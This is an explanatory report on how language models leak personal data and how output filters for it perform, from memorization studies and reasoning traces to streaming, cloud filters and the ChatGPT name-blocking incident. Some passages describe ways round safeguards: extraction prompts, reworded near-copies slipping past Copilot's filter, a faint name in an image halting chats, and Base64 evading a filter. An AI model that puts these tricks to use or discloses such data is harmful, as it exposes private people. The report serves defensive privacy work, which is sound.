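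Szep and colleagues also counted an answer as a match if it contained any name from the letters, even the wrong one. More elaborate prompts raised these matches for the small model from 1,604 to about 46,000, which the researchers take as a sign that simple prompts underestimate memorization. But the original model produced about as many with the same prompts, so most of the increase probably comes from common names.

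Further training can also reduce leakage. Szep and colleagues trained the fine-tuned 8B model to prefer texts with masked personal data over the originals. It then produced none of the correct names, and matches with any name in the letters fell from 5,469 to 18. Its score on the follow-up plans dropped from 0.74 to 0.70.

These models reproduced much less than the GPT-2 models that Lukas and colleagues trained on court rulings. The studies used different methods, but they also trained their models differently. The GPT-2 models learned to write the rulings themselves, including the names, while the hospital models learned to write only the follow-up plans, from which the researchers had removed the personal data. A company that fine-tunes a model on past customer emails is therefore probably at greater risk if the model learns to write those emails than if it only learns to sort them.

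### Differences between languages

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (*The Model's Language Matters*, 2025) fine-tuned a small model on medical sentences in each of four languages and counted the distinct stretches of training text each model reproduced. The table compares their results with those of the two studies that measured personal data.

| Language | Stretches of text from five-word prompts (Mishra and colleagues) | Personal data, synthetic financial texts (Szep and colleagues) | Exact email addresses, largest model (Luo and colleagues) |
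|---|---|---|---|
| English | Under 1,000 | High | 1.05% |
| Spanish | Over 6,000 | High | 1.4% |
| French | About 1,200 | Middle | 1.7% |
| Italian | Over 8,000 | Low | 2.4% |

Italian ranks highest in two of the studies and lowest in the other. Mishra and colleagues suggest that repetition and the way models split words into tokens make some languages easier to extract. But they used a different starting model for each language, so differences between the models could explain the results. Szep and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training one model on all seven of their languages together. Most of the differences they found were only two to four percentage points.

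In the test by Luo and colleagues, the model reproduced about 3.3% of Swedish email addresses and the same share of Finnish ones, the highest rates of any language, but none of the Chinese ones. These differences probably reflect how easy the addresses are to guess. Email addresses mostly use Latin letters, so a name in a Latin-script text reveals more of the address than a name in Chinese characters.

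### Adding and removing people's data

A developer who finds that a model reproduces someone's address can delete it from the training data and retrain the model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that this can expose other people. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. Then they repeated these steps:

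1. Give the model 25,000 short snippets of web text and collect every training address in its output.
2. Delete those addresses from the training text.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on what remains.

The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the previous model had not. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts extracted no more addresses. Randomness in training did not explain this, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a relatively high probability, so they were probably close to appearing from the start.

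Adding data can have a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on all the addresses produced 283 of them, compared with 57 for a model fine-tuned on half. The model fine-tuned on all the addresses was also more likely to produce those that were in both training sets. In the most extreme case, a group of addresses appeared more than seven times as often after the researchers added other people's addresses to the training data.

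Some addresses began to appear in the model's outputs only after it had trained on later text, and shared names seem to cause much of this. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such addresses. When they repeated the training without the later passages that contained the same names, all but ten stopped appearing. Some of the 177 may have been guesses, because the experiment counts any output that matches a training address, and more examples teach the model how such addresses are formed.

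Developers therefore need to test a model again after each deletion, including for people whose data the model did not output before. Borkar and colleagues say that the technical reports on Google's Gemini and Gemma models include tests for memorized personal data. They also say that developers and researchers usually test only the final model. Those tests cover the model that people use, but the results may no longer hold once a customer fine-tunes it.

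### How detectors limit the counts

Almost all these studies use detectors to find personal data, so their counts leave out whatever the detectors miss. The Pythia test covers only email addresses, IP addresses, and US and Canadian phone numbers. Borkar and colleagues searched only for email addresses, and Luo and colleagues required phone numbers to start with a plus sign and a country code. A model could reproduce someone's home address or medical history without affecting any of these results. Nasr and colleagues used a language model alongside their patterns to catch items such as "sam AT gmail DOT com", which most email patterns would miss.

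False alarms can raise the counts. Lukas and colleagues used taggers from Flair and Presidio both to list the personal data in the training text and to find it in the output. If a tagger marks the name of a law as a person in both places, the name counts as leaked personal data. They report that 30% of the marked strings were real, meaning that the strings were in the training text, not that anyone confirmed they were personal data.

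### Rates closer to ordinary use

None of these experiments used normal conversations. The closest were Luo and colleagues' generic prompts, which ask for a list of email addresses or phone numbers. In 640,000 outputs for each type, their largest model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that were in the training data, in each case about 0.3% of those it generated. Some of the matching phone numbers may be coincidences, because the model generated about 740,000 phone numbers.

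The large difference from the 85.8% that Nasr and colleagues found is not surprising, because their prompts made the model copy training text, whereas a request for a list of phone numbers encourages it to invent them. An output filter would probably flag most of the invented numbers too, including any that happen to belong to real people.

These models are also older or much smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots, and most had no training to refuse requests for private details. The closest figure for a deployed chatbot is the 0.02% of tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo copied before the researchers changed their prompts, but it covers every kind of text, including licences and news. Hsu and Berlin's count of phone numbers in real conversations doesn't show how often chatbots reveal memorized data either, because it does not separate memorized numbers from typed or invented ones.

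## Experiments with detectors placed on outputs

Very few studies have put a detector between a model and its reader and measured what gets through. One compares several filters on the same outputs. The others either test a single filter or test none and measure the disclosures that a filter would have to catch.

### Personal data in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* tested whether this makes them repeat personal data from the prompt. Each test gave a model one synthetic detail, such as an email address, and then asked for it back. Six models each went through 100 tests for each of 11 types of data, first with a plain question and again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. An output counted as a leak if the reasoning or the answer contained the whole detail.

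| Model | Leaks, plain question | Leaks, with reasoning | Best filter (risk-weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% | GLiNER2 (0.933) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 77.0% | Rules (0.637) |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% | GLiNER2 (0.668) |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.5% | 99.1% | Claude Opus as judge (0.998) |
| Qwen3 | 64.8% | 93.6% | Claude Opus as judge (0.964) |
| Mixtral | 92.5% | 99.5% | Claude Opus as judge (0.995) |
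| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% | |

The reasoning may not account for the whole increase, because the reasoning prompt is also more direct. It tells the model that it has been given the detail and asks what it is, while the example of a plain question asks the model to list any email addresses "relevant for the study".

A second experiment varied how much five of the models could reason, and tested them on six types of data. The leak rate rose from 39% with no reasoning to 57% with up to 138 tokens and 67% with up to 1,035. The increase beyond 138 tokens came entirely from o3, whose answers were often cut off at the lower limits.

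"Leak" is a strong word for these outputs. The researchers assume a chatbot that is not supposed to repeat personal data, but the prompts they print do not tell it that, and the user is asking for a detail that the user supplied. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models repeat personal data unasked, though the outputs are still useful for comparing filters.

### Five filters on the same outputs

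The researchers ran five filters on the outputs with reasoning. The first is a set of rules that match simple signs, such as an @ in an email address or a plus sign in a phone number. The second is a small classifier that uses the frequency of words and word pairs. The others are GLiNER2 and two language models used as judges, o4-mini and Claude Opus. Each filter classified whether an output as a whole leaked personal data. The researchers gave GLiNER2 and the judges the type of personal data to look for, which a deployed filter would not have.

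The risk-weighted F1 is a weighted average over the 11 types. Names, sex, job titles and companies have a weight of 1; dates of birth, phone numbers, and email, IP and device addresses have a weight of 3; and card and social security numbers have a weight of 9. The second column below pools the detailed counts for all six models. The last row, calculated from the same counts, is for a hypothetical filter that flags everything.

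| Filter | Leaking outputs flagged | Average recall as published | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39% | 41% | 0.632 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 34% | 32% | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 97% | 56% | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 49% | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 90% | 85% | 0.741 |
| Flagging every output | 100% | – | 0.789 |

No filter performs best for every model, but the researchers consider GLiNER2 the safer choice for a model whose behavior is unknown, because its worst score (0.619) is far above the Claude Opus judge's (0.256).

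The detailed results do not support that advice. Only one of DeepSeek-R1's 100 outputs about card numbers contained the card number, and GLiNER2's F1 of 0.020 for this type means it flagged all 100. The same calculation for the other types and models indicates that GLiNER2 flagged nearly all of the 504 clean outputs from every model except o3. It did much better on o3, where it caught 95% of the leaks and flagged about 11% of the 399 clean outputs.

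This also explains the gap between 97% and 56% in the table. GLiNER2's published recall matches the average of the share of leaking outputs that it flagged and the share of clean outputs that it did not flag. For five of the models, the second share is about zero.

GLiNER2 may have reacted to phrases such as "credit card number" in the reasoning, or to numbers that the model had altered or invented. O3 often replied only that it could not share its reasoning, so the detector had little to mark.

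Risk-weighted F1 hardly penalises these false alarms because 86% of the outputs contain a leak. A filter that flagged everything would score higher than GLiNER2 on every model except o3, and would have a higher average than either judge. Such a filter would be useless on ordinary traffic, where most answers contain no personal data.

The rules have no pattern for names, sex, job titles or companies, so they missed all 2,359 leaks of those types. They caught 67% of the other leaks, including every email address, device address and card number, with almost no false alarms. Their pattern for social security numbers requires hyphens, and they found only 32% of these numbers overall.

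The Claude Opus judge was inconsistent. It caught all 197 social security numbers in the outputs of Llama and Mixtral but none of the 74 in the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, although its instructions listed social security numbers as high-risk. A language model used as a filter can also cause leaks itself. During development, the judge sometimes gave long answers that echoed its instructions, so the researchers told it not to repeat or quote anything.

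The researchers list latency among their measures but report no times for the filters.

### Ten-turn conversations

People also ask follow-up questions, and a model might disclose a little more with each answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) measured this for memorized contact details. They used GPT-J and two Pythia models, whose training data includes the Enron emails. In some conditions, a search system added two Wikipedia passages to every prompt. The model received either the whole conversation or only the current message. For each condition, they ran 200 ten-turn conversations three times, with different random seeds.

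In the main test, the first message was the opening of a real Enron email. The next nine were fixed phrases such as "Please call me at".

To separate memorized from retrieved data, the researchers searched the Wikipedia text for all 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in the Enron emails, and found none. The search did return 65 strings that looked like email addresses, such as "folding@home", and 14 that looked like phone numbers, most of them ISBNs.

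They counted an address or phone number as newly disclosed only if it met three conditions:

1. It exactly matched an item from the Enron emails.
2. It had not appeared in an earlier reply in the same conversation.
3. It was not in the model's input at that turn, which includes the passages, any earlier turns the model could see, and the current message.

If the first message contains one employee's address and the model repeats it, the repetition does not count. If the model then gives a second employee's address at turn 3, repeats it at turn 4 and adds a phone number at turn 6, the total for the conversation is two. The third condition matters a great deal because 29% to 53% of all matches in the main experiment were already in the input.

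| Model | No search, history cleared | No search, history kept | Search, history cleared | Search, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

The table shows the average number of items disclosed per conversation. With search on, keeping the conversation history multiplied this number by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping only the previous turn had about the same effect as keeping all previous turns.

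Search reduced disclosure mostly by adding unrelated text to the prompt. With the history cleared, random Wikipedia passages produced at least 91% of the reduction that search did.

Most new items of personal data appeared in the first three turns. When the Pythia models had neither search nor history, many more appeared at turns 8 and 10, where the message mentioned Enron. Disclosure therefore seems to depend more on what the user asks than on how long the conversation has lasted.

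Khaderi and colleagues did not test an output filter. Every item they counted was complete within one reply, so a filter that checks replies one at a time could in principle catch all of them. Such a filter would miss a phone number split across two replies, but so would the study's exact matching.

A filter that checks only the reply also cannot distinguish a new disclosure from an address the user has just typed. Comparing the reply with the input would solve this. If an application masks an address on the screen but keeps the original reply in the model's context, the model can use the address again in later turns.

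### Invented personal data

Much of what looked like personal data in these conversations was not from the Enron emails. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the new strings that looked like email addresses were real Enron addresses, and 21% to 40% of those that looked like phone numbers were real Enron numbers. About 0.3% of the contact details in the lists that Luo and colleagues requested appeared in the training data.

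Flagging a phone number that the model invented may not be a false alarm, because the number could still belong to someone. Khaderi and colleagues calculated that a guesser who took the first six digits from the model's output and chose the last four at random would hit an Enron phone number 4% to 7% of the time. The chance of reaching anyone at all is higher, because many other people and companies have numbers that begin with the same six digits.

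Studies differ in how they treat invented details. *Safer Reasoning Traces* counts only details from the prompt, so flagging an invented number is a false alarm. In a deployed filter, it is usually safer to mask a plausible invented number if the answer presents it as someone's real contact details. But masking such numbers in a short story or a sample customer file would spoil the text the user asked for.

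Developers can avoid some of this conflict by telling the model to use reserved values in examples, such as addresses at example.com and North American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199. An exclusion list can then let those values through, but this works only when the model follows the instruction.

### Disclosures without a recognisable string

Some disclosures contain no number or address that a pattern could find. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that remember earlier sessions. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A third session includes a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling program at a named clinic. Later the user asks for a packing list, and the agent may write that the user is attending counselling at that clinic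 on that date.

The researchers built 288 synthetic cases of this kind and ran each three times with six memory systems. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers in the main test, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of the three runs in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. When it could read all the earlier sessions in full, the figure was 22.9%.

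A detector could mark the date and perhaps the clinic, but it would also mark them in a harmless appointment reminder. Yang and colleagues instead tested a second language model as an output filter, which could pass an answer, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal. The filter reduced disclosure but also led to more refusals on tasks that asked for ordinary content.

The sensitive fact was never needed for the task. Of the answers that disclosed it, 11% completed the task, compared with 18% of the others. Deleting that fact should therefore have little effect on how useful an answer is, whereas a refusal also removes anything useful in the answer.

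Another option is to rewrite the answer. *CTIGuardian* (2025) describes a language model that removes sensitive details from a fine-tuned model's outputs while keeping the text natural, so that the removal does not draw attention. The result reads better than text with visible redactions, but readers who do not know that something is missing may rely on an incomplete answer.

A filter on the final answer also covers only one of the ways data can leak from a multi-agent system. *AgentLeak* (2026) lists seven, including messages between agents, shared memory and monitoring logs. The agent frameworks it examined had no comparable protection for these messages or the shared memory. An agent could therefore pass a customer's full record to another agent even if the customer sees only a masked answer.

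### Streaming and split identifiers

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. The text arrives in small chunks, and an identifier can fall across two of them. Suppose the shop's answer from the earlier example arrives like this:

1. "The courier will call 901-55"
2. "5-0143 on arrival."

Neither chunk contains a complete phone number, so a filter that checks each chunk alone releases both, and the customer sees the whole number.

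If a number is split between chunks after its fifth digit, a filter that joins the new chunk to the earlier text finds the number, but the first five digits are already on the screen. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that checks the accumulated text before releasing each chunk and withholds the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. In 101,653 test cases, the filter made the same decisions as a program that rescanned the whole text every time. Its patterns are for prohibited text in general, not for personal data. Frost is chief technology officer of the company that uses the filter.

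When output is streamed, a filter for personal data has to start withholding text at the first character that could begin an identifier. If it withholds only the last chunk of a ten-digit phone number, and that chunk is a single digit, the reader already has the other nine and needs at most ten guesses to find it.

Chunk boundaries can also cause false alarms. If the order number 7031184215 arrives in two halves, the first half, "70311", matches the pattern for a five-digit ZIP code because nothing follows it yet. Frost gives a similar example, in which a pattern for the word "cat" matches until the next letter turns it into "cats". Waiting for one more character prevents both errors.

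How much text to hold back depends on the detector. A phone number is short, so a pattern matcher needs only a few dozen characters. A detector that uses context needs more, because the words that explain a number may come after it. A tagger such as Privacy Filter can use well over 100 tokens of later text. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens per second, waiting for 128 more tokens delays each word by about 2.6 seconds.

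As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026), a filter for harmful content, collects the text into sentences and releases each one after checking it. Checking by sentence would keep the courier's number in one piece and include any explanation later in the same sentence. It would not help with a table or a form, where the heading that explains a number may be many lines away.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for text, since checking it is fast. Frost timed pattern matching on 16,384 characters of output in chunks of 64 characters. Rescanning all the text after every chunk took a total of 97 milliseconds, while resuming where the previous scan stopped took 30 milliseconds. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning took 12 milliseconds and resuming took 29.

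Learned filters take longer than pattern matchers but can often keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several filters that look for harmful content. If the filter is slower than the model, the reader waits a little for the first words and then sees text at the filter's pace.

The simplest solution is to check the whole answer before showing any of it. This avoids splitting identifiers and gives the detector all the context. But the reader has to wait for the model to finish, and the median wait was about nine seconds in the tests by Yashwant and colleagues.

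## Observations of filters in use

Most of what the public knows about deployed filters comes from visible failures and from the documentation of the companies that run them. The failures include a filter that blocked answers it should have allowed, and assistants that gave out private phone numbers.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not finish an answer containing the name David Mayer. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, ChatGPT would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then delete the text it had shown and display "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended, so users had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*).

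404 Media reported the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for David Mayer, but according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, other names still triggered the error, including both professors' and David Faber's.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The later statement confirms that a separate tool stopped the answers, but does not explain how it worked. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* attributes the errors to hard-coded filters, meaning fixed rules for particular names. This inference is plausible because a model that declines a request usually words its refusal differently each time. The tool also seems to have checked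 answers as they streamed, because users saw the beginning of an answer before it disappeared.

A list of names cannot distinguish between people who share a name, and many people are called David Mayer. Suppose 100 answers contain a listed name, but only five are about the person the list is meant to protect. The filter stops all 100, so its recall is perfect and its precision is 5%. Better string matching cannot help, because every match is already exact. The filter would need other details, such as a profession or a home town, to tell the namesakes apart.

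The same list can also miss the person it is meant to protect. If it contains only "Jonathan Turley", the filter won't block an answer about "Professor Turley". Adding "Turley" by itself would catch that answer but also block answers about every other Turley.

Ending the whole chat made each false alarm more disruptive than masking the name, which would have removed only two words, and it gave attackers something to exploit. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that the name David Mayer in faint, barely legible lettering in an image could interrupt a ChatGPT session. Someone could hide a listed name in a document in the same way to stop a chatbot from summarizing it.

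### Private details in assistants' answers

In the two recent disclosures described earlier, Meta's assistant gave out a private person's phone number and ChatGPT gave out a reporter's former number. ChatGPT probably retrieved the reporter's number from a document, but the origin of the number in the Meta case is unknown.

In 2023, Turley wrote that ChatGPT had falsely reported that he had been accused of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. This may be why his name was later blocked, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A detector does not check whether a statement is true, so it would mark Turley's name in a correct biography as readily as in this accusation.

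A detector could have marked both phone numbers, but it could not have told from the answer alone where they came from. The company running the chatbot can find out more by searching for the number in three places:

1. If it is in the conversation, the user probably supplied it.
2. If it is in a web page or file that the assistant opened, the assistant probably retrieved it.
3. If it is only in the training data, the model may have memorized it or guessed it by chance.

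A number found in none of these is probably invented. Outsiders can rarely make this search because they do not have the training data or a record of what the assistant opened.

Knowing a number's source would not always be enough to decide whether to mask it. The reporter asked for their own former number, and the document containing it was apparently public. But a stranger could have asked the same question, and a filter that checks only the answer has no information about who asked.

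These cases are also weak evidence of how often detectors miss personal data, because it is not publicly known whether a filter checked either answer.

### Output filters from cloud providers

Companies that run chatbots on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud can turn on the provider's own filter. Amazon's is part of Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's is part of the Azure content filter, and Google's is part of Model Armor. The main sources are AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, Microsoft's page on its personal data filter and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

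| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Learned model, plus the customer's own patterns | Not stated | Not stated |
| Names and addresses | Yes | Yes | Not in basic mode |
| What it can do with a detected item | Report it, mask it or block the answer | Flag it or block the answer | Report it or block the answer; masking only in advanced mode |
| National identity and tax numbers | US, Canada and UK | More than 50 countries | US only in basic mode |

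Amazon describes its filter as a learned model that uses context. The model apparently detects all 31 built-in types of personal data, including email addresses and card numbers, which many hybrid filters detect with patterns. Customers can add regular expressions for other types, such as booking numbers. These expressions cannot use lookaround, which checks neighbouring text without including it in the match, so a pattern that requires "TN" before a ZIP code would also mask "TN".

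Google's basic mode covers only card numbers, financial account numbers, US social security and taxpayer numbers, and two kinds of Google Cloud credentials. In the shop's answer from the earlier example, it could find the card number but not the name, address or phone number. Google recommends the advanced mode, in which customers choose which types of data to detect, because the basic list is mainly for the United States.

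Microsoft illustrates its filter with the sentence "Contact me at john@example.com or call 555-0123". Both are the kind of placeholder reserved for examples, so they should not reach anyone. A filter that flags them is working as Microsoft describes, but a developer whose chatbot writes sample code or training materials might count both as false alarms.

The Azure filter also may not be running. In a December 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft listed the filter as a preview feature that was off by default and checked only the model's output. If a chatbot on Azure leaks a phone number, it may be because nobody turned the filter on.

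### Languages and missing context

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists 17 languages for the personal data filter, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Polish, and warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. The list omits Russian, Turkish and Indonesian, although the newer version of Amazon's harmful content filter supports all three. A company using both filters could therefore block hate speech in Turkish but miss leaked phone numbers.

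A filter can support a language without recognizing the identity numbers of the countries that use it. Amazon's filter covers Dutch and French but has no built-in type for Belgium's national number, so a Belgian company would have to write its own pattern. Microsoft's filter covers identity numbers from many more countries. Microsoft says it trained and tested its Content Safety models in eight languages, which do not include Dutch, but it does not say whether this list applies to the personal data filter. An older version of the Google Cloud overview mentions English and other languages for Google's filter.

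Short answers may be a problem in any language. Amazon advises customers to avoid sending single words or short phrases to its filter, because the model needs context to identify personal data. But if a user asks "What is the courier's number?", the answer may be just the number. Model Armor checks each prompt and each answer separately, so it cannot use the question to classify the digits.

In a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Model Armor Not Detecting PII When Sensitive Values Lack Context*, Model Armor masked the card number in "He paid with 4012-8888-8888-1881" but apparently did not mask it when the number was the whole text. The number passes the Luhn check, so a simple pattern matcher would have found it both times. This is one person's report about prompts rather than outputs, and the post does not give the filter's settings, which may explain the result. But OpenAI's own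 tests of its Privacy Filter showed a similar weakness.

A developer could reduce the problem by sending the filter both the question and the answer. The filter might then also mark details that the user typed, so the developer would need to ignore anything it marks in the question.

### When the filter is late or unavailable

Amazon and Microsoft both hold back streamed text by default until the filter has checked it, and offer a faster mode that shows the text immediately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the faster mode cannot mask personal data, so the filter can only block the rest of the answer after it finds a problem.

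In Microsoft's faster mode, the warning may come about 1,000 characters after the text that caused it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The shop's answer is under 300 characters, so the customer could read the name, address and card number before the filter reacted. Microsoft recommends that developers using this mode have their own software remove text already on the screen. That would hide the card number from later viewers, but the customer might already have read it.

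Bifrost, a third-party product that connects applications to Model Armor, avoids late warnings by waiting for the whole answer before checking it.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure still completes a request if the filter is down or too slow, so an answer can also reach the reader unchecked. The response has the usual success code, and only an error message in the filter's results shows that the check did not run. A developer who doesn't look for that message could have an unfiltered chatbot without knowing it. A hospital might prefer to show no answer in this case, but its developers would have to write that rule themselves.

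These filters leave some text unchecked. Amazon's does not check what a model sends to other programs, so an agent can write a customer's email address to a file unmasked. Google's does not decode formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Most people cannot read a phone number in Base64, but a programmer can decode it in seconds.

### Filters on prompts and training data

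A filter can also remove personal data before it reaches the model. Rampart, which the US government's National Design Studio released in June 2026, does this in the user's browser. Groot and Coristine (2026) explain in *Introducing Rampart* that regular expressions and validity checks find formatted items such as social security, card and phone numbers. A small language model, MiniLM, finds names and street addresses.

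In one example, "My name is Maria Garcia" becomes "My name is [GIVEN_NAME] [SURNAME]" before the message leaves the browser, so the chatbot never receives the name and cannot repeat it. The browser stores the real name and puts it back into the chatbot's reply. This step restores only the user's own details, so it would not stop the reply from giving out someone else's phone number.

Rampart also leaves some details unmasked so that the chatbot can give a useful answer. In one example it masks the street address but keeps the town, state and ZIP code, and in another it keeps a monthly income of $1,950. These details are quasi-identifiers, and in a small town a few of them together could identify someone.

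Rampart's detector is 14.7 MB and takes about 12 seconds to download at 10 megabits per second. Groot and Coristine estimate that OpenAI's Privacy Filter would take 38 minutes at the same speed. Rampart supports seven languages, all written in the Latin script, and its developers describe it as an early version.

Airbnb's engineering blog introduces a system that detects and replaces personal data in the company's messages, reviews and support chats before AI training. FORSMILE's *Airbnbの「AI学習の前に個人情報を消す仕組み」* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog's November 2026 post, describes the system as an extended version of Presidio. Airbnb added patterns for its own listing and gift card numbers. It also replaced spaCy's tagger with GLiNER for names and places, which raised precision on both.

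Presidio's standard context check matches single words, so it could not match "gift card", and "card" alone also appears next to credit card numbers. To fix this, Airbnb added a check for whole phrases and scored them higher than single words.

Airbnb usually replaces personal data with realistic invented values, because a model might learn to reproduce placeholder tags. If a type of identifier has a reserved range, the system takes the invented value from that range so that the value cannot match a real identifier. Names have no such range, so a model trained on the resulting text could output an invented name. A filter would flag that name, and it might belong to a real person.

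The company measures recall and precision separately for each language and type of data, and gives recall more weight. It releases a new version only if results don't get worse for any combination of language and data type. But according to FORSMILE, the post shows accuracy as shaded circles in a chart, without numbers. The chart suggests the system is weak on Japanese names and places.

### The missing error rates

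The Amazon, Microsoft and Google documentation described above gives no miss rate or false positive rate for personal data in live outputs. Google describes the risk of false positives at different settings as "very low", "moderate" or "high", but adds that confidence levels work differently for its sensitive data filter.

Competitors have published some figures from test sets. Groot and Coristine compared Rampart with five other detectors. In December 2026, the Lisbon company Opami published a test of its own product, reported in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* (Constantin, 2026). The table shows how much of the listed personal data each detector found or hid.

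| Detector | Rampart's test | Opami's test |
|---|---|---|
| Rampart | 98.4% | – |
| Opami Protect | – | 91.7% |
| Privacy Filter | 97.4% | 36.1% |
| Presidio | 65.0% | 31.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 63.8% | – |
| Google Cloud DLP | – | 40.5% |

Each developer's product ranks first in that developer's own test. Rampart's test texts come from the same synthetic collection as some of its training data, and the published comparison gives only recall. Opami's founder built the model and ran all the tests himself, although the company has since released the test data and scoring program.

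Privacy Filter's results differ by 61 percentage points between the two tests. Rampart's test covers seven languages and Opami's covers 39. Opami's test also seems to count organization names, because Presidio's result rose to 36.4% when organization detection was turned on. Privacy Filter has no category for organizations. Neither result can be used to estimate how much personal data Privacy Filter would miss in a chatbot's answers.

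A company that runs a filter could measure the filter's errors on real traffic. Google recommends starting in a mode that logs detections without blocking anything, then checking the false positive rate on typical traffic.

Measuring how often a filter misses personal data takes much more reading. If reviewers find no personal data in 3,000 randomly chosen answers that the filter passed, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such answers contains any. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 a day with missed personal data.

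Amazon's filter includes the original value of each detected item in the report it returns to the application, even when it masks that value in the answer. Developers need the value to check whether the detection was correct, but storing these reports creates a new collection of the personal data the filter was supposed to hide.

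## What an output filter can and cannot guarantee

A company can make an absolute promise that its chatbot will never output certain strings, but not that it will output very little personal data or that its answers will reveal nothing about anyone.

### Blocking exact strings

The shop from the earlier example can guarantee that its chatbot never outputs 16 digits in a row. A program searches every answer for the pattern and withholds any that contain it, so there is no miss rate to measure. The guarantee holds only if the check always runs. Azure's filter, for example, lets answers through when it is down.

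It also covers only specific strings, so the same information written differently can get through. A filter that looks for 16 digits in a row would miss "4111-1111-1111-1111". The shop could remove hyphens and spaces before checking, but the filter would still miss a card number spelled out in words.

Developers can also block exact copies of training text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that works while the model is writing:

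1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The program checks whether this token and the nine before it form a sequence that occurs in the training data.
3. If they do, the program sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.

Searching the whole training set for every token would take too long, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that always flags a stored sequence but occasionally flags one it does not contain. Storing every ten-token sequence in the 800 GB Pile would take 40.5 GB, compared with 1.6 GB for only the repeated sequences. The experiments used sequences that occur at least ten times.

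The filter blocks every stored sequence, but it can still let personal data through. Someone's phone number may appear only once or twice in the training data, in which case the smaller table would not include it. A phone number can also be shorter than ten tokens. If a web page contains "For bookings, call Dana Whitlock on 901-555-0143" and the model outputs "Her number is 901-555-0143", the two may have no ten-token sequence in common. Checking shorter sequences would catch the number but would also block many ordinary phrases.

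Near-copies also get past the filter. When it blocked the exact text, models often continued with a spelling error, different spacing or "&" instead of "and". GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar filter in 2022. The filter blocked a well-known function from the game Quake, but Copilot wrote the whole function once the researchers had translated the variable names into French.

The harm a near-copy can do depends on what has changed. A phone number with one wrong digit no longer reaches its owner, but a number with spaces instead of hyphens still does. A description of someone's illness still reveals private information if it contains a spelling error.

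### How misses add up

The measured recall of a detector that matches more than exact strings is an average. If the detector has a 98% chance of finding each item of personal data, independently of the others, it has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding all of 100 items and an 87% chance of missing at least one.

| Recall | At least one miss in 10 items | In 100 items | In 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
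| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A detector needs a recall of about 99.95% to keep the chance of missing any of 100 items at 5%. Confirming that recall with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 labelled items with no misses.

A miss matters only if the model outputs the item in the first place. The expected number of leaks is

leaks = N × p × (1 − r)

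where N is the number of answers, p is the average number of items per answer and r is the recall. With a million answers a day, one item per thousand answers and 98% recall, 20 items a day get through. If the developer makes the model output personal data a tenth as often, the number falls to two, the same as if recall had risen to 99.8%.

An estimate of how much personal data escapes an output filter must use the detector's recall on the items that actually appear in the output. Suppose a developer uses the same detector, with 98% recall, to clean the training data and to filter the output. If the two steps were independent, only 0.04% of items would escape both. But the detector has already missed any personal data that the model memorized from the cleaned training data. It will probably miss much of that data again in the output, so more than 0.04% of items would escape both steps.

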